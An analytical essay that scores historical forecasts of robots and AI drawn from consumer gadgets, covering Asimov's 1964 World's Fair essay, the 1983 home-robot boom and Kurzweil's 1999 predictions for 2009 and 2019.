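# Predicting AI and robots from consumer gadgets: how the forecasts turned out

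## What counts as a prediction from gadgets, and how to score one

A gadget extrapolation is a forecast about robots or artificial intelligence (AI) based mainly on the recent progress, sales or failings of a consumer product. Newspaper columnists, company executives and professional futurists have made such forecasts since at least the early 1980s, when they based them on home computers. Later forecasts were based on voice assistants and cars with driver-assistance systems. Most of these forecasters were pundits, which here means people who forecast in public for a general audience without stating a method. A pundit may know a great deal, and some ran the companies whose products they were talking about.

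In the usual argument, product A was once crude and expensive, then reached most homes within a decade or two. Robots (or AI) today look like product A did at its start, so the forecaster expects them to follow the same path on roughly the same timetable. In the pessimistic version, product B was supposed to be clever but keeps getting things wrong or has stopped selling, so the forecaster concludes that AI won't live up to its larger promise either.

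Both versions depend on two premises: that the gadget resembles the thing forecast in whatever made the gadget succeed or fail, and that the gadget's history is typical of such products. Forecasters rarely argue for either premise. The second is often weaker, since forecasters tend to pick a product because its history was striking.

### Four terms from the study of forecasting

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. To take the outside view is to forecast from how those cases went, ignoring the details of the present one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, gives an example from the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished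 similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. Their earlier essays were the reference class, and the students would have forecast correctly if they had used what they remembered about them.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the method in three steps for large building projects. The planner finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and then places the new project within that spread. With ordinary forecasting, rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7 percent on average and drew about half the passengers forecast, and cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years.

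Flyvbjerg also retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

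A gadget extrapolation has a reference class with only one member, though it can look like an outside view because it also reasons from the past. Studying one curriculum team that finished could not have shown that 40 percent of such teams give up. Flyvbjerg concedes that suitable classes are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. Both limits matter for robots and AI, and forecasters still disagree about which class to use.

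A trend forecast extends a measured series of numbers by a stated rule. For example, in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (1964), a newspaper essay imagining life fifty years on, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov put the world's population at about 3 billion, doubling every 40 years. Extended to 2014, that rule gives 3 × 2^(50/40), or about 7.1 billion. Asimov forecast 6.5 billion because he expected birth control to have slowed the growth. The actual figure was about 7.1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014), an anniversary report card on the essay. The rule alone was more accurate than Asimov's adjusted forecast, though with one number and rounded inputs this may be luck.

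Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the share of predictions that come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90 percent chance, about ninety of them happen. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains that calibration matters because getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who claimed 90 percent confidence in each, but the expected result for someone who claimed 50 percent. Good calibration can also take little skill, since anyone can give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Pundits seldom state probabilities, so one can only count their hits and misses.

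### The scoring rule

A forecast about machines can contain up to three claims. A capability claim is that a machine can do the task, a product claim is that people can buy the machine, and an adoption claim is that many people use it. Pundits often treat the three as one, but in practice some can come true without the others. Scientific American could not sort Asimov's forecasts into hits and misses alone, so it added a category for technologies that were feasible but not yet commonplace. Moving sidewalks, for instance, had reached airports but never spread to city streets.

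In *Futurism's Track Record*, a short forum post, Muehlhauser gave the impression, from reading many old technology forecasts, that futurists had been fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often too optimistic about dates. They also seemed to show little ability to tell which feasible things would make popular products. The post gives no count to support this. If this is roughly right, a single grade for a whole forecast would average futurists' skill at judging feasibility with their weakness at predicting dates and popularity.

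After the split, each claim gets a deadline. A forecast for a named year is due at the end of that year, and a forecast for "within ten years" is due ten years after publication. Each claim then receives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| True | The claim held at the deadline |
| Partly true | A substantial part of the claim held, or it held only for some places or users |
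| Late | The claim was false at the deadline and came true afterwards |
| False | The claim was false at the deadline and has not come true since |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts, or the forecaster said only that something might happen |

A wrong forecast also has a direction. It was too early if the forecaster's date came before the event, and too late if the event came first. The verdict describes the machine and the direction describes the forecast, so a claim with the verdict "late" always comes from a forecast that was too early. If someone says a product is decades away and it reaches the shops sooner, the forecast was too late.

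Vagueness causes the most trouble in scoring. The Open Philanthropy review quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have moved on "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services are "many", and whether a machine that beats people at chess but can do nothing else has a high IQ. By contrast, anyone with the statistics can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A loosely worded forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, or if the surrounding text makes clear what the forecaster meant.

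The rule doesn't account for difficulty, which is a weakness because the easiest way to be right is to predict what everyone already expects. The consultancy Arb Research did rate difficulty when it scored old predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Its scale ran from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). But such a rating requires guessing what people found obvious decades ago, which adds a second judgement to the first. For the cases below, it seems safer just to note when a forecast risked little.

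### Asimov's robots of 2014, scored in full

Asimov wrote the 1964 essay after visiting the World's Fair in New York, where General Electric showed how home appliances had changed since 1900 and IBM showed computers that translated Russian into English. He based his argument about robots on the IBM exhibit, asking what fifty more years might bring "if machines are that smart today". He predicted that much smaller versions of such computers would serve as the brains of robots.

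Asimov's essay makes the same inference as a prediction from gadgets, though it is strictly only a related case because no household could buy the computers on show. He reasons from a machine that does one impressive thing (translating text) to a machine that does something quite different (tidying a room), and calling both machines "smart" hides the difference. His conclusion is unusually modest. He wrote that robots would exist but would "neither be common nor very good in 2014".

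When the date arrived, commentators disagreed about whether this was right. Digital Trends' *10 predictions that Isaac Asimov got right 50 years ago* listed it among five that Asimov got wrong, because robots were already vacuuming floors, mowing lawns and defusing explosives. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* put the same sentence among the forecasts that were almost exactly right. Gizmodo's *Asimov’s 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* called the passage "right on the nose", because humanoid robots such as Honda's Asimo were still novelties. Econlib (2013) called the sentence "Very broad, but ok as far as it goes."

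Splitting the sentence into separate claims resolves most of the disagreement. The claim that robots would exist is at most a product claim, and although it was true, it was unlikely to be wrong.

The claim that robots would not be common is about adoption, so sales figures can test it. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 4.7 million robots sold for personal and domestic use in 2014, including toys, according to Robohub's *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018* (2015). For household robots alone, meaning vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and window cleaners, the federation reported sales of 3.7 million in 2015, up 11 percent on the year before, which implies about 3.3 million in 2014. That is about one for every 2,100 people in a world of 7.1 billion. Even ten years of sales at the 2014 rate would have meant more than 200 people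 per robot, so the claim was true. The examples in Digital Trends show that people could buy useful robots, but they don't show that most people had one.

"Very good" might be too vague to score on its own, since someone thinking of the best laboratory machines would answer differently from someone thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner. But Asimov went on to describe a showpiece robot housemaid, "large, clumsy, slow-moving", that could tidy, clean, work the appliances and sort litter into things to keep and things to throw away. He evidently considered even this robot less than very good. The robots that households were buying in 2014 did one chore each, so by his standard the claim was true.

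The essay makes other claims about machines, and they did not all do so well.

| Asimov's claim about 2014 | Part | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will exist | Product | True | None |
| Robots will not be common | Adoption | True | None |
| Robots will not be very good | Capability | True, by Asimov's yardstick | None |
| Robots for gardening will have appeared | Product | True | None |
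| IBM may exhibit a robot housemaid at the 2014 fair | Capability | Too vague to score | None recorded |
| Machines will do nearly all routine jobs better than people | Capability | False | Too early |

The housemaid goes unscored because Asimov wrote only that IBM "may" show one, and because, as Karnofsky notes, there was no World's Fair in 2014 to show it at. The forecast about routine jobs was far off. In 2014 people still did most of the world's cooking, cleaning and driving, and did much of it better than any machine. Digital Trends nevertheless marked the forecast as a clear hit, citing factory robots and touchscreens in shops. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Asimov's sentence saying robots would be few and poor, since it has machines outdoing people at almost every routine job. He can therefore seem sober or excitable depending on which sentence a reader quotes.

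### How the cases were chosen, and the bias in the choice

The seven cases below run from the home-robot boom of 1983 to the humanoid robots on offer in 2026. Each has a dated text in the forecaster's own words, a link to some consumer product, and a forecast old enough to check at least in part. These requirements bias the selection towards famous people and memorable phrases. If a columnist in a local paper wrote in 1985 that home robots would disappoint for a generation, the forecast was right but has probably left no trace. Asimov's rather dull sentence survived because he was famous and its anniversary was a round number.

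Many of the forecasters also had something to sell. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, where planners deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, where they knowingly skew a forecast to win approval or money. The verdicts cannot show which was present, and an executive's forecast for the company's own product may contain both.

People usually collect old predictions to make a point. The Open Philanthropy review notes that those who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts, while those who doubt it list a few that were badly wrong. Nobody has a random sample of what pundits have said about robots and AI, but Karnofsky came closer than most. He chose three writers because they were known for their fiction, regardless of how good their forecasts were, and had Arb collect every prediction it could find in about a third of their nonfiction. The programmer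 Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of futurists, but then added better forecasters from memory and admits that this reintroduces bias.

Even in a careful sample, the hit rate depends on which predictions are included and how the ambiguous ones are counted. Of Asimov's long-range predictions, Arb judged 23 correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous. The hit rate is 44 percent if the ambiguous ones are left out, 35 percent if they all count as misses and 56 percent if they all count as hits. Among predictions only about what technology could do, the rate is 73 percent, again without the ambiguous ones, and among the hard ones with a definite date it is 83 percent (five out of six). Karnofsky grants that there is no clear benchmark for a good rate.

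Graders also differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI models from 2024 score one of Asimov's articles on Arb's scale. The models gave the same score as Arb's human graders on seven of the ten predictions that matched.

A percentage would mean even less for the seven cases, because they over-represent the most quotable failures by an unknown amount. It would mainly measure what people remember.

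## 1983: from home computers to home robots

Within a decade of the first kits in 1975, the home computer had become a mass-market product. Kominski's *Computer Use in the United States* (1988), a Census Bureau report, puts the number of American households with one in October 1984 at about 7 million, or 8.2 percent. About 70 percent of those households had acquired their computer in 1983 or 1984. Meanwhile, a few small companies had begun to sell home robots, and writers in the computer magazines thought these were beginning to follow the same path.

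### The argument in the magazines

In May 1983, David Thornburg, an associate editor of the magazine COMPUTE!, wrote in *The Robots Are Coming* that "the domestic robot in 1983 reminds me of the home computer in 1978". He recalled that there had been little to do with a computer in 1978, and that most of the software industry worked out of spare rooms and garages. Early buyers helped to find uses for computers, and he expected robot owners to do the same for robots. He also compared factory robots to business computers, since both were large machines built for particular tasks. By that analogy, robots that people controlled at home might matter as much as personal computers had. He thought domestic robots could replace the technological wonders of the day.

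Thornburg's June column, *Androids And Robots*, begins with a short story in which a visitor to an aerospace company meets Bothrey, an android that recognizes the visitor's voice, answers questions and shows him round the plant. Thornburg used "android" for any mobile robot with its own computer that could adapt to what its sensors detected. With about seven months left in the year, he believed that "by the end of 1983, androids like Bothrey will be serving us" in similar jobs.

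In November, Gordon McComb (1983) surveyed the market in *Personal robots*, an article for another magazine, Creative Computing. He chose an earlier date for the comparison, writing that "personal robotics is where personal computers were in the early-to-mid 70's". Computing had taken nearly ten years to flourish, but he thought useful robot programs might come sooner. Programs for jobs such as home security, vacuuming or bartending would be commonplace perhaps "as soon as three to five years from now". One of them might do for robots what the word processor WordStar and the spreadsheet VisiCalc had done for computers. He also expected robot prices to fall as those of digital watches and pocket calculators had, until it was "impractical for you not to own one".

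McComb therefore had three precedents, whereas most forecasts based on gadgets use only one. But all three products had succeeded, and they had become cheaper largely because chips had. Bill Gates compared robots with computers again in 2007, after the boom had ended.

Neither writer exaggerated what the robots of 1983 could do. Thornburg said they were largely tools for "discovery, experimentation, and entertainment". McComb compared their intelligence to a six-to-nine-month-old baby's and said they catered to "the hobbyist and the gadgeteer". Both put their hopes in future software.

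### What the robots could do

The articles mainly covered four machines. Heath, known for its electronics kits, made HERO 1. RB Robot, of Golden, Colorado, made RB5X. Androbot, a start-up backed by Atari's founder Nolan Bushnell, made Topo and was developing B.O.B., short for "Brains on Board". The details below come from McComb, except for B.O.B.'s sensors, which Thornburg listed.

| Robot | Price | Memory | Sensors | Arm |
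|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO 1 | $1,500 as a kit, $2,500 assembled | 4 kB | Ultrasound, light, sound | Yes, lifting up to 16 ounces |
| RB5X | $1,495 | 8 kB | Ultrasound, eight bumpers, a photocell | Optional extra |
| Topo | $495, or $795 with speech | None, since a home computer controlled it | A circuit that stopped jammed motors | No working arm |
| B.O.B. | $2,995 (announced) | 3 MB | Five ultrasonic, two infrared | No |

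HERO 1 was the only one of the four that came with an arm. Its owner had to enter each movement on a keypad or steer the robot through it with a wired hand control. The robot could detect an adult up to 15 feet away, which made it a passable burglar alarm. Its "voice recognition" worked by counting syllables. Because "7-Up" and "Mountain Dew" both have three, a robot programmed to fetch either a Coke or a 7-Up would bring a 7-Up to anyone who asked for a Mountain Dew.

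RB5X navigated by bumping into things and remembering which evasive moves had worked. When its battery ran low, it looked for a strip of white tape on the floor and followed it to the charger. Topo only carried out commands from a nearby computer. Androbot's brochure called Topo "A Mobile Extension of Your Personal Computer", according to History of Information's *Nolan Bushnell Introduces the Androbot TOPO*. Thornburg had owned a Topo for a few weeks. He had used it to help teach programming to third graders, and had made it dance while he played the piano.

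B.O.B. had roughly 750 times as much memory as HERO 1. Androbot designed it to move around a home, seek out people and tell them jokes, but it had no arms and could not pick anything up. Its infrared sensors helped it tell people from furniture, though Thornburg noted that they also picked up fireplaces. Robot Workshop's *Androbot Robots*, a collector's history, reports that an engineer at the company remembered a heat sensor that could mistake a filing cabinet for a person. Thornburg described B.O.B. as commercially available, and McComb listed its price beside the others, but Androbot never brought it to market.

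### Sales, and what became of the makers

Ohno's history of the boom, *Robotic, But Lovable* (2018), reports that HERO 1 sold 14,000 units and RB5X sold 800. Androbot made 650 of its first Topo model and sold 120. Arctec, which began by making add-ons for HERO, sold about 60 units of its Gemini, the most advanced home robot of 1985. *Heathkit Hero Robots*, on the collectors' site The Old Robots, reports that Heath also sold 4,000 of the smaller HERO Jr and 3,000 of the later HERO 2000, and that Heath's sales were spread over about eight years.

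That makes about 22,000 robots. The total is rough because it omits the later Topos and because some accounts from the time put RB5X sales in the thousands. It also overstates how many robots reached homes, since Heath designed HERO 1 for teaching.

Personal computers sold about 6 million units in their first eight years, 1975 to 1982, counting offices as well as homes. The first, the Altair, sold only "a few thousand units in 1975", according to *Total Share* (Reimer, 2012). Estimated sales for the whole industry then rose to about 258,000 in 1978 and 4.9 million in 1983. Concrete figures for the late 1970s are scarce, as the history page *Was the TRS-80 once the top-selling computer?* notes, but no plausible correction would close a gap this wide.

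McComb's choice of date fits these figures better than Thornburg's. In 1978 alone, people bought more than ten times as many computers as all the robots counted above. The home robot of 1983 was much closer in sales to the Altair of 1975. But computer sales rose to about 150,000 a year by 1977, and robot sales never had a similar rise.

J. M. Cabet, a consultant and chairman of Consultech International, made the boldest forecast of the boom. In April 1984 Cabet estimated that American homes had about 4,000 personal robots, and predicted 4 to 5 million by 1990, or about 5 percent of households. The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house* reported the forecast without giving Cabet's reasoning. For the forecast to come true, robots would have had to spread about as fast as computers had. Even if all 22,000 robots had gone to American homes, the forecast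 would have been about 200 times too high. Computers were in 13.7 million American households by 1989, according to Tech Monitor.

Androbot failed first. Many of the Topos it shipped in May 1983 arrived broken, according to a collector quoted by Ohno. By the industry's first congress, in April 1984, the company had missed deadlines and lost important staff. Its sales projection of $25 million relied partly on B.O.B., but it closed before B.O.B. was ready. Arctec's parent company shut it down late in 1986. RB Robot's assets passed to a new owner in 1985, and RB5X was still on sale in 2018. Heath could continue because robots were a sideline to its educational kits, and it supported the HERO line until 1995. The line then went to Mobile Ed Productions in Michigan, which sold it in 2002 to the enthusiast interviewed in *Robert Doerr of HERO*.

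### Scoring the claims

McComb qualified the date of his main forecast with "perhaps", so it seems fair to allow the full five years, to November 1988. Owners could buy some programs by then, including an intruder alarm for RB5X, but these could hardly have been commonplace because the robots that ran them were rare. In April 1986, about halfway to the deadline, D'Ignozio (1986) told COMPUTE! readers in *The Robot Inside You* about HERO Jr, a robot "toddler" that sang songs to a trashcan.

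One of McComb's three examples did become an ordinary household product. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002, 19 years after his article and 14 years after the deadline, and households now buy millions of robot vacuums a year. His forecast counts as late. Cabet's is also late if a robot that only cleans floors counts as a personal robot, but it is false if a personal robot has to do several jobs, as the Monitor's article suggests.

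| Claim | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornburg: with a little more software, today's robots can carry things, patrol the house and play games | Capability | 1983 | Partly true | Too early |
| Thornburg: androids will work as tour guides | Capability | End of 1983 | Late | Too early |
| Thornburg: domestic robots will be the next great consumer technology | Adoption | None given | Too vague to score | None recorded |
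| McComb: household robot programs will be commonplace | Adoption | November 1988 | Late | Too early |
| McComb: prices will fall until it is impractical not to own a robot | Adoption | None given | Too vague to score | None recorded |
| Cabet: 4 to 5 million robots in American homes | Adoption | End of 1990 | Late, counting robot vacuums | Too early |
| Cabet: the basic price will fall to about $1,000 | Product | April 1987 | True | None |

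Thornburg's claim about the robots of his day is only partly true. People had to load whatever a robot carried, and a Topo robot on patrol could not detect a burglar. The robot tour guides he predicted did not arrive until the late 1990s, when mobile robots began showing visitors around museums.

Cabet's price forecast came true within the year, when Heath released HERO Jr at $1,000 assembled or about $600 as a kit. By 1985 Bushnell's next company, Axlon, was selling a small programmable robot called Andy for $119.95. Prices at the cheap end had fallen much as the forecasters expected, but few households bought a robot.

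### Why a better program was not enough

Bushnell, like McComb, thought that robots lacked only the right program. He told Friedland (1985), in *Atari's Founder Goes Robotic*, that the breakthrough had not yet come and that the industry needed "a VisiCalc for robots". But VisiCalc's task was much easier than any household robot's. The user typed in the numbers and read the results off the screen, so the program only had to do arithmetic, which computers already did well. An owner could make a computer with almost no software useful by buying one good program.

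To fetch a drink, a robot has to find the refrigerator, open it, pick out the right can, grip it without dropping it and carry it back past the furniture. If a person does the difficult parts, the robot saves little work. *Social Home Robots* (Ackerman, 2018) pointed out that with most of the 1980s robots, someone first had to put the object in the gripper or on the tray. Androbot planned a special refrigerator, the AndroFridge, from which B.O.B. could collect cans. The company seems to have found it easier to change the kitchen than to build a robot that could use an ordinary one.

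More memory would not have solved this. B.O.B. had plenty for its day and still confused people with warm objects. More memory allowed longer programs, but nobody in 1983 knew how to write one that could reliably recognize and handle the things in an ordinary kitchen, and the robots lacked the cameras and hands to use it. Thornburg missed the same difficulty in the comparison with industry. Business and home computers both worked on text and numbers, but factory and home robots faced different conditions. A factory robot could repeat one movement because the factory put each part in the same place every time, and homes are not arranged that way.

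Home computers did not sell on usefulness alone. In Kominski's survey, only 53 percent of adults with a computer at home used it. Among those who did, 45 percent played video games, 40 percent kept household records and 33 percent did word processing. So Bushnell had some reason to bet that "Fun sells." Unlike a home robot, though, a computer bought for games could also be used to write letters.

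Ohno suggests that Androbot's faulty products and missed deadlines also hurt the industry, and that B.O.B. might have made it more sustainable. The Gemini is some evidence against this. It kept a map of the house, recharged itself and took spoken commands, yet people scoffed when its makers listed these abilities. According to Michael Fowler, one of its engineers, people wanted a machine that could wash dishes and clothes, clean the house and do the windows. The Gemini cost $8,995 at first and $6,995 later, so price must have put off many buyers, but HERO Jr was far cheaper and sold only 4,000. Nobody offered a robot as capable as the Gemini at HERO Jr's price, so the effects of price and limited abilities are hard to separate completely.

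McComb ended his article with a list of tasks he wanted a robot to do. Several required no hands, such as waking him up, watching the house and reading to him. Phones, smart speakers and home automation later took over jobs of this kind. The list also included fetching the mail, mixing a drink and opening a can of soda, which all required grasping.

Vacuuming was the exception, a real chore that a robot could do without grasping anything. RB Robot showed a vacuum attachment for RB5X in 1983, but short running times and poor navigation kept it out of production. Floor cleaning turned out not to need very good navigation. The Roomba sold for 13 years before any model kept a map of the home, although the Gemini had kept one in 1985.

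## 1999: Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

The writers who forecast home robots in 1983 knew how quickly the home computer had caught on, but they guessed their dates. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also started from the home computer, but he worked from a graph of prices. He had built a machine that read books aloud to blind people and had developed commercial speech-recognition systems. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, sometimes down to what people would wear.

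The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, advised readers to take the forecasts very seriously because "Kurzweil is not given to hype". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made the book one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

### From the price of computing to daily life

Kurzweil begins with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential curves, even through wars and recessions (Kurzweil, 2010, *How My Predictions Are Faring*). His main evidence is the amount of computation a dollar buys, which he traces back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Moore's law, by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the latest part of the curve. When engineers could no longer shrink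 vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way.

He also thought the growth was speeding up. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was a student, and that the next billionfold gain would take 25 years. Kurzweil was a student in the late 1960s, and a billionfold gain is about 30 doublings, so his figures would mean a doubling about every 16 months in the past and every 10 months in the future.

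He then forecast the speed of computers at prices a household might pay. In 2009 a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations per second. In 2019 a $4,000 computer would do 20 quadrillion, which he took to be the capacity of the human brain (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second at each connection). This would require a dollar to buy 5,000 times as much computation after ten years, doubling about every ten months. Yet when Kurzweil later spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the price of computation halved every year, which gives a gain of only about 1,000 times over ten years. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* also points out that the book's timeline prices the 2019 machine at $1,000, not $4,000.

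So far the method is a trend forecast, which can be checked against numbers. But most of the book's statements are about the devices people will own and what they will do with them, which the trend alone can't predict. Kurzweil had to judge what a given amount of computing would make possible, and then what people would want. In his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes, he called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In a passage that readers discussed in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked* (2021), he expected brain-scale hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software to match around 2030.

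### Two assessments by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organized the most systematic gradings of the book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes how he graded the 2009 forecasts. He split the text into 172 statements and asked volunteers from two online forums to mark each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say that they could not decide. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them delivered a total of 531 judgments. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order, so nobody could pick out the easy ones.

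Armstrong gave Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told graders not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and not to mark a statement down for being obvious. In total, 42 percent of their judgments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia, whose members could choose which statements to grade, was harsher, with 30 percent of judgments in the true categories and 57 percent in the false ones.

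Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own forecasts. He thought even 30 percent accuracy was well above chance, but when readers asked what accuracy chance would produce, he said his judgment was a subjective impression.

The 2019 assessment was larger. Armstrong recruited graders through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), and 34 of them returned 3,078 judgments on 105 statements. Most graded all 105. Half of the judgments were "false" and another 15 percent were "weakly false", while about 12 percent each were "true" and "weakly true". Kurzweil's predictions got no extra years to come true this time, so the two results are not strictly comparable, though two more years would probably not have made many more of the statements true.

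Armstrong told the graders to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had expected students to take classes and people to hold meetings mainly at a distance, and in 2020 many suddenly did. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to do both in person.

Every grader chose "false" for five statements. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that a caller's image could pass for a person who was physically there. He also predicted that fully convincing artificial touch would be widely available, and that people would use it for medical examinations and for sex, often preferring it even when their partner was nearby. The statement that graders rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue, a prediction that did not depend on the price of computing.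 The statement rated next truest was more impressive. It said that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

### How the same forecaster can score 7 or 86 percent

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86 percent of them correct. Dan Luu, in a 2022 survey of futurists, put the figure at 7 percent. They graded different lists of predictions and used different standards for what counted as correct.

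| Grader | What they graded | What counts as a hit here | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | Judgments of true or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | Judgments of true or weakly true | 30% |
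| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | Judgments of true or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

The first three rows cover the same forecasts from the same book, split into 108, 147 or 172 predictions depending on who divided them. How they are split affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one hit out of two even though the only interesting part of the forecast had failed. A scorer who required the whole sentence to be true would have given him no hits.

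The gap widens as a sentence makes more claims. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being true, a grader who marks them separately should expect to mark 60 percent correct, while a grader who requires all three to be true should expect to pass only 22 percent of such sentences. One reader regraded a batch of predictions that Armstrong had graded as more than 50 percent correct and, requiring every part to be true, found only 10 to 20 percent correct.

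Kurzweil also graded his own predictions leniently. He marked as correct his prediction that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewelry, citing, among other examples, a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that most portable computers had no keyboard, since music players and cameras were computers too. To get close to a dozen computers on and around each person, he counted the ones inside a printer and a wireless headset, and pointed out that newer processors had several cores.

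John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, objected to this in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil complained that critics read him too literally, but relied on his exact wording when it helped him. He said his forecast that eyeglasses would contain displays was right because a few such glasses existed and he had never claimed they would be common. But he had claimed that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and Rennie cited a market survey that expected them to make up only about 6 percent of the non-memory chip market even by 2015.

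Kurzweil rated 12 of the 147 predictions "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Without them, his score falls to 78 percent. Under the scoring rule used for the other cases, such a prediction is late at best. For example, he predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012.

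Kurzweil defended this leniency by citing his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test (convince human judges that it is a person) by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil wrote, he would lose the money but his picture of the future would still be right, because his critics were saying that it would take centuries or never happen. This is a fair point about the critics, but it fits poorly with his reason for studying trends, which was that most inventions fail because of bad timing. As Rennie noted, anyone who had planned a business around Kurzweil's dates for automatic translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble.

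Luu's figure of 7 percent calls for as much caution as Kurzweil's 86 percent. Luu graded a list of predictions from Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the list in support of the 86 percent. The list mixes predictions from several books and includes many for 2019, which were bolder than those for 2009. Luu counted 4 hits out of 59, excluding statements too vague to judge. Counting three arguable cases as hits would make the score 7 out of 62, or 11 percent. Most of the hits were safe predictions, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants.

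Luu also averaged the marks for each statement in Armstrong's 2019 data. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Luu therefore objected to reading Armstrong's 12 percent as the share of predictions that came true. He is right, because it is a share of judgments. But 3 percent is too harsh a replacement, because graders have to be nearly unanimous for an average to land at either end of the scale, and a few strict ones can keep a statement that most accept from rounding to "true". By either count, false statements far outnumbered true ones.

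### The 2019 statements in late 2026

Armstrong suggested looking at the predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade early, and in 2039, in case progress was half as fast as he expected. It is too soon for either test, but some statements have already changed. The forum post *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* reproduces the book's timeline for 2019, and most of the claims below come from it.

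| Kurzweil's claim about 2019 | Part | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can hold a two-way spoken conversation | Capability | Late |
| Most interaction with computers is by speech and gesture | Adoption | False |
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated companions | Adoption | Partly true |
| Simulated teachers do most of the teaching | Adoption | False |
| People mainly communicate through displays in glasses and contact lenses | Adoption | False |
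| A $1,000 computer matches the brain's 20 quadrillion calculations per second | Product | False |
| Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable | Adoption | False |

Voice assistants in 2019 could set a timer or play a song, but they couldn't follow a conversation beyond a question or two. Conversational AI made real spoken exchanges possible a few years later, so the capability arrived later than Kurzweil forecast. People still mostly use computers by typing, tapping and clicking. A swipe on a touchscreen may count as a gesture, but Kurzweil paired gestures with speech, and speech has not become the usual way to use a computer.

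The claim about companions was the easiest to satisfy because people only had to be "beginning" to have such relationships. Some were in 2019, with chatbots such as Replika, but these conversed poorly, and few people treated a program as a teacher or carer. AI programs have since become capable tutors, but schools still depend on human teachers, whom Kurzweil had expected to become mostly counselors and mentors.

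Glasses with built-in displays existed by 2019, and anyone can buy a pair in 2026. But phones remain the main way to communicate and go online, and display contact lenses are still not on sale. The forecast for household robots was little more accurate, since most homes do not have even a robot vacuum cleaner.

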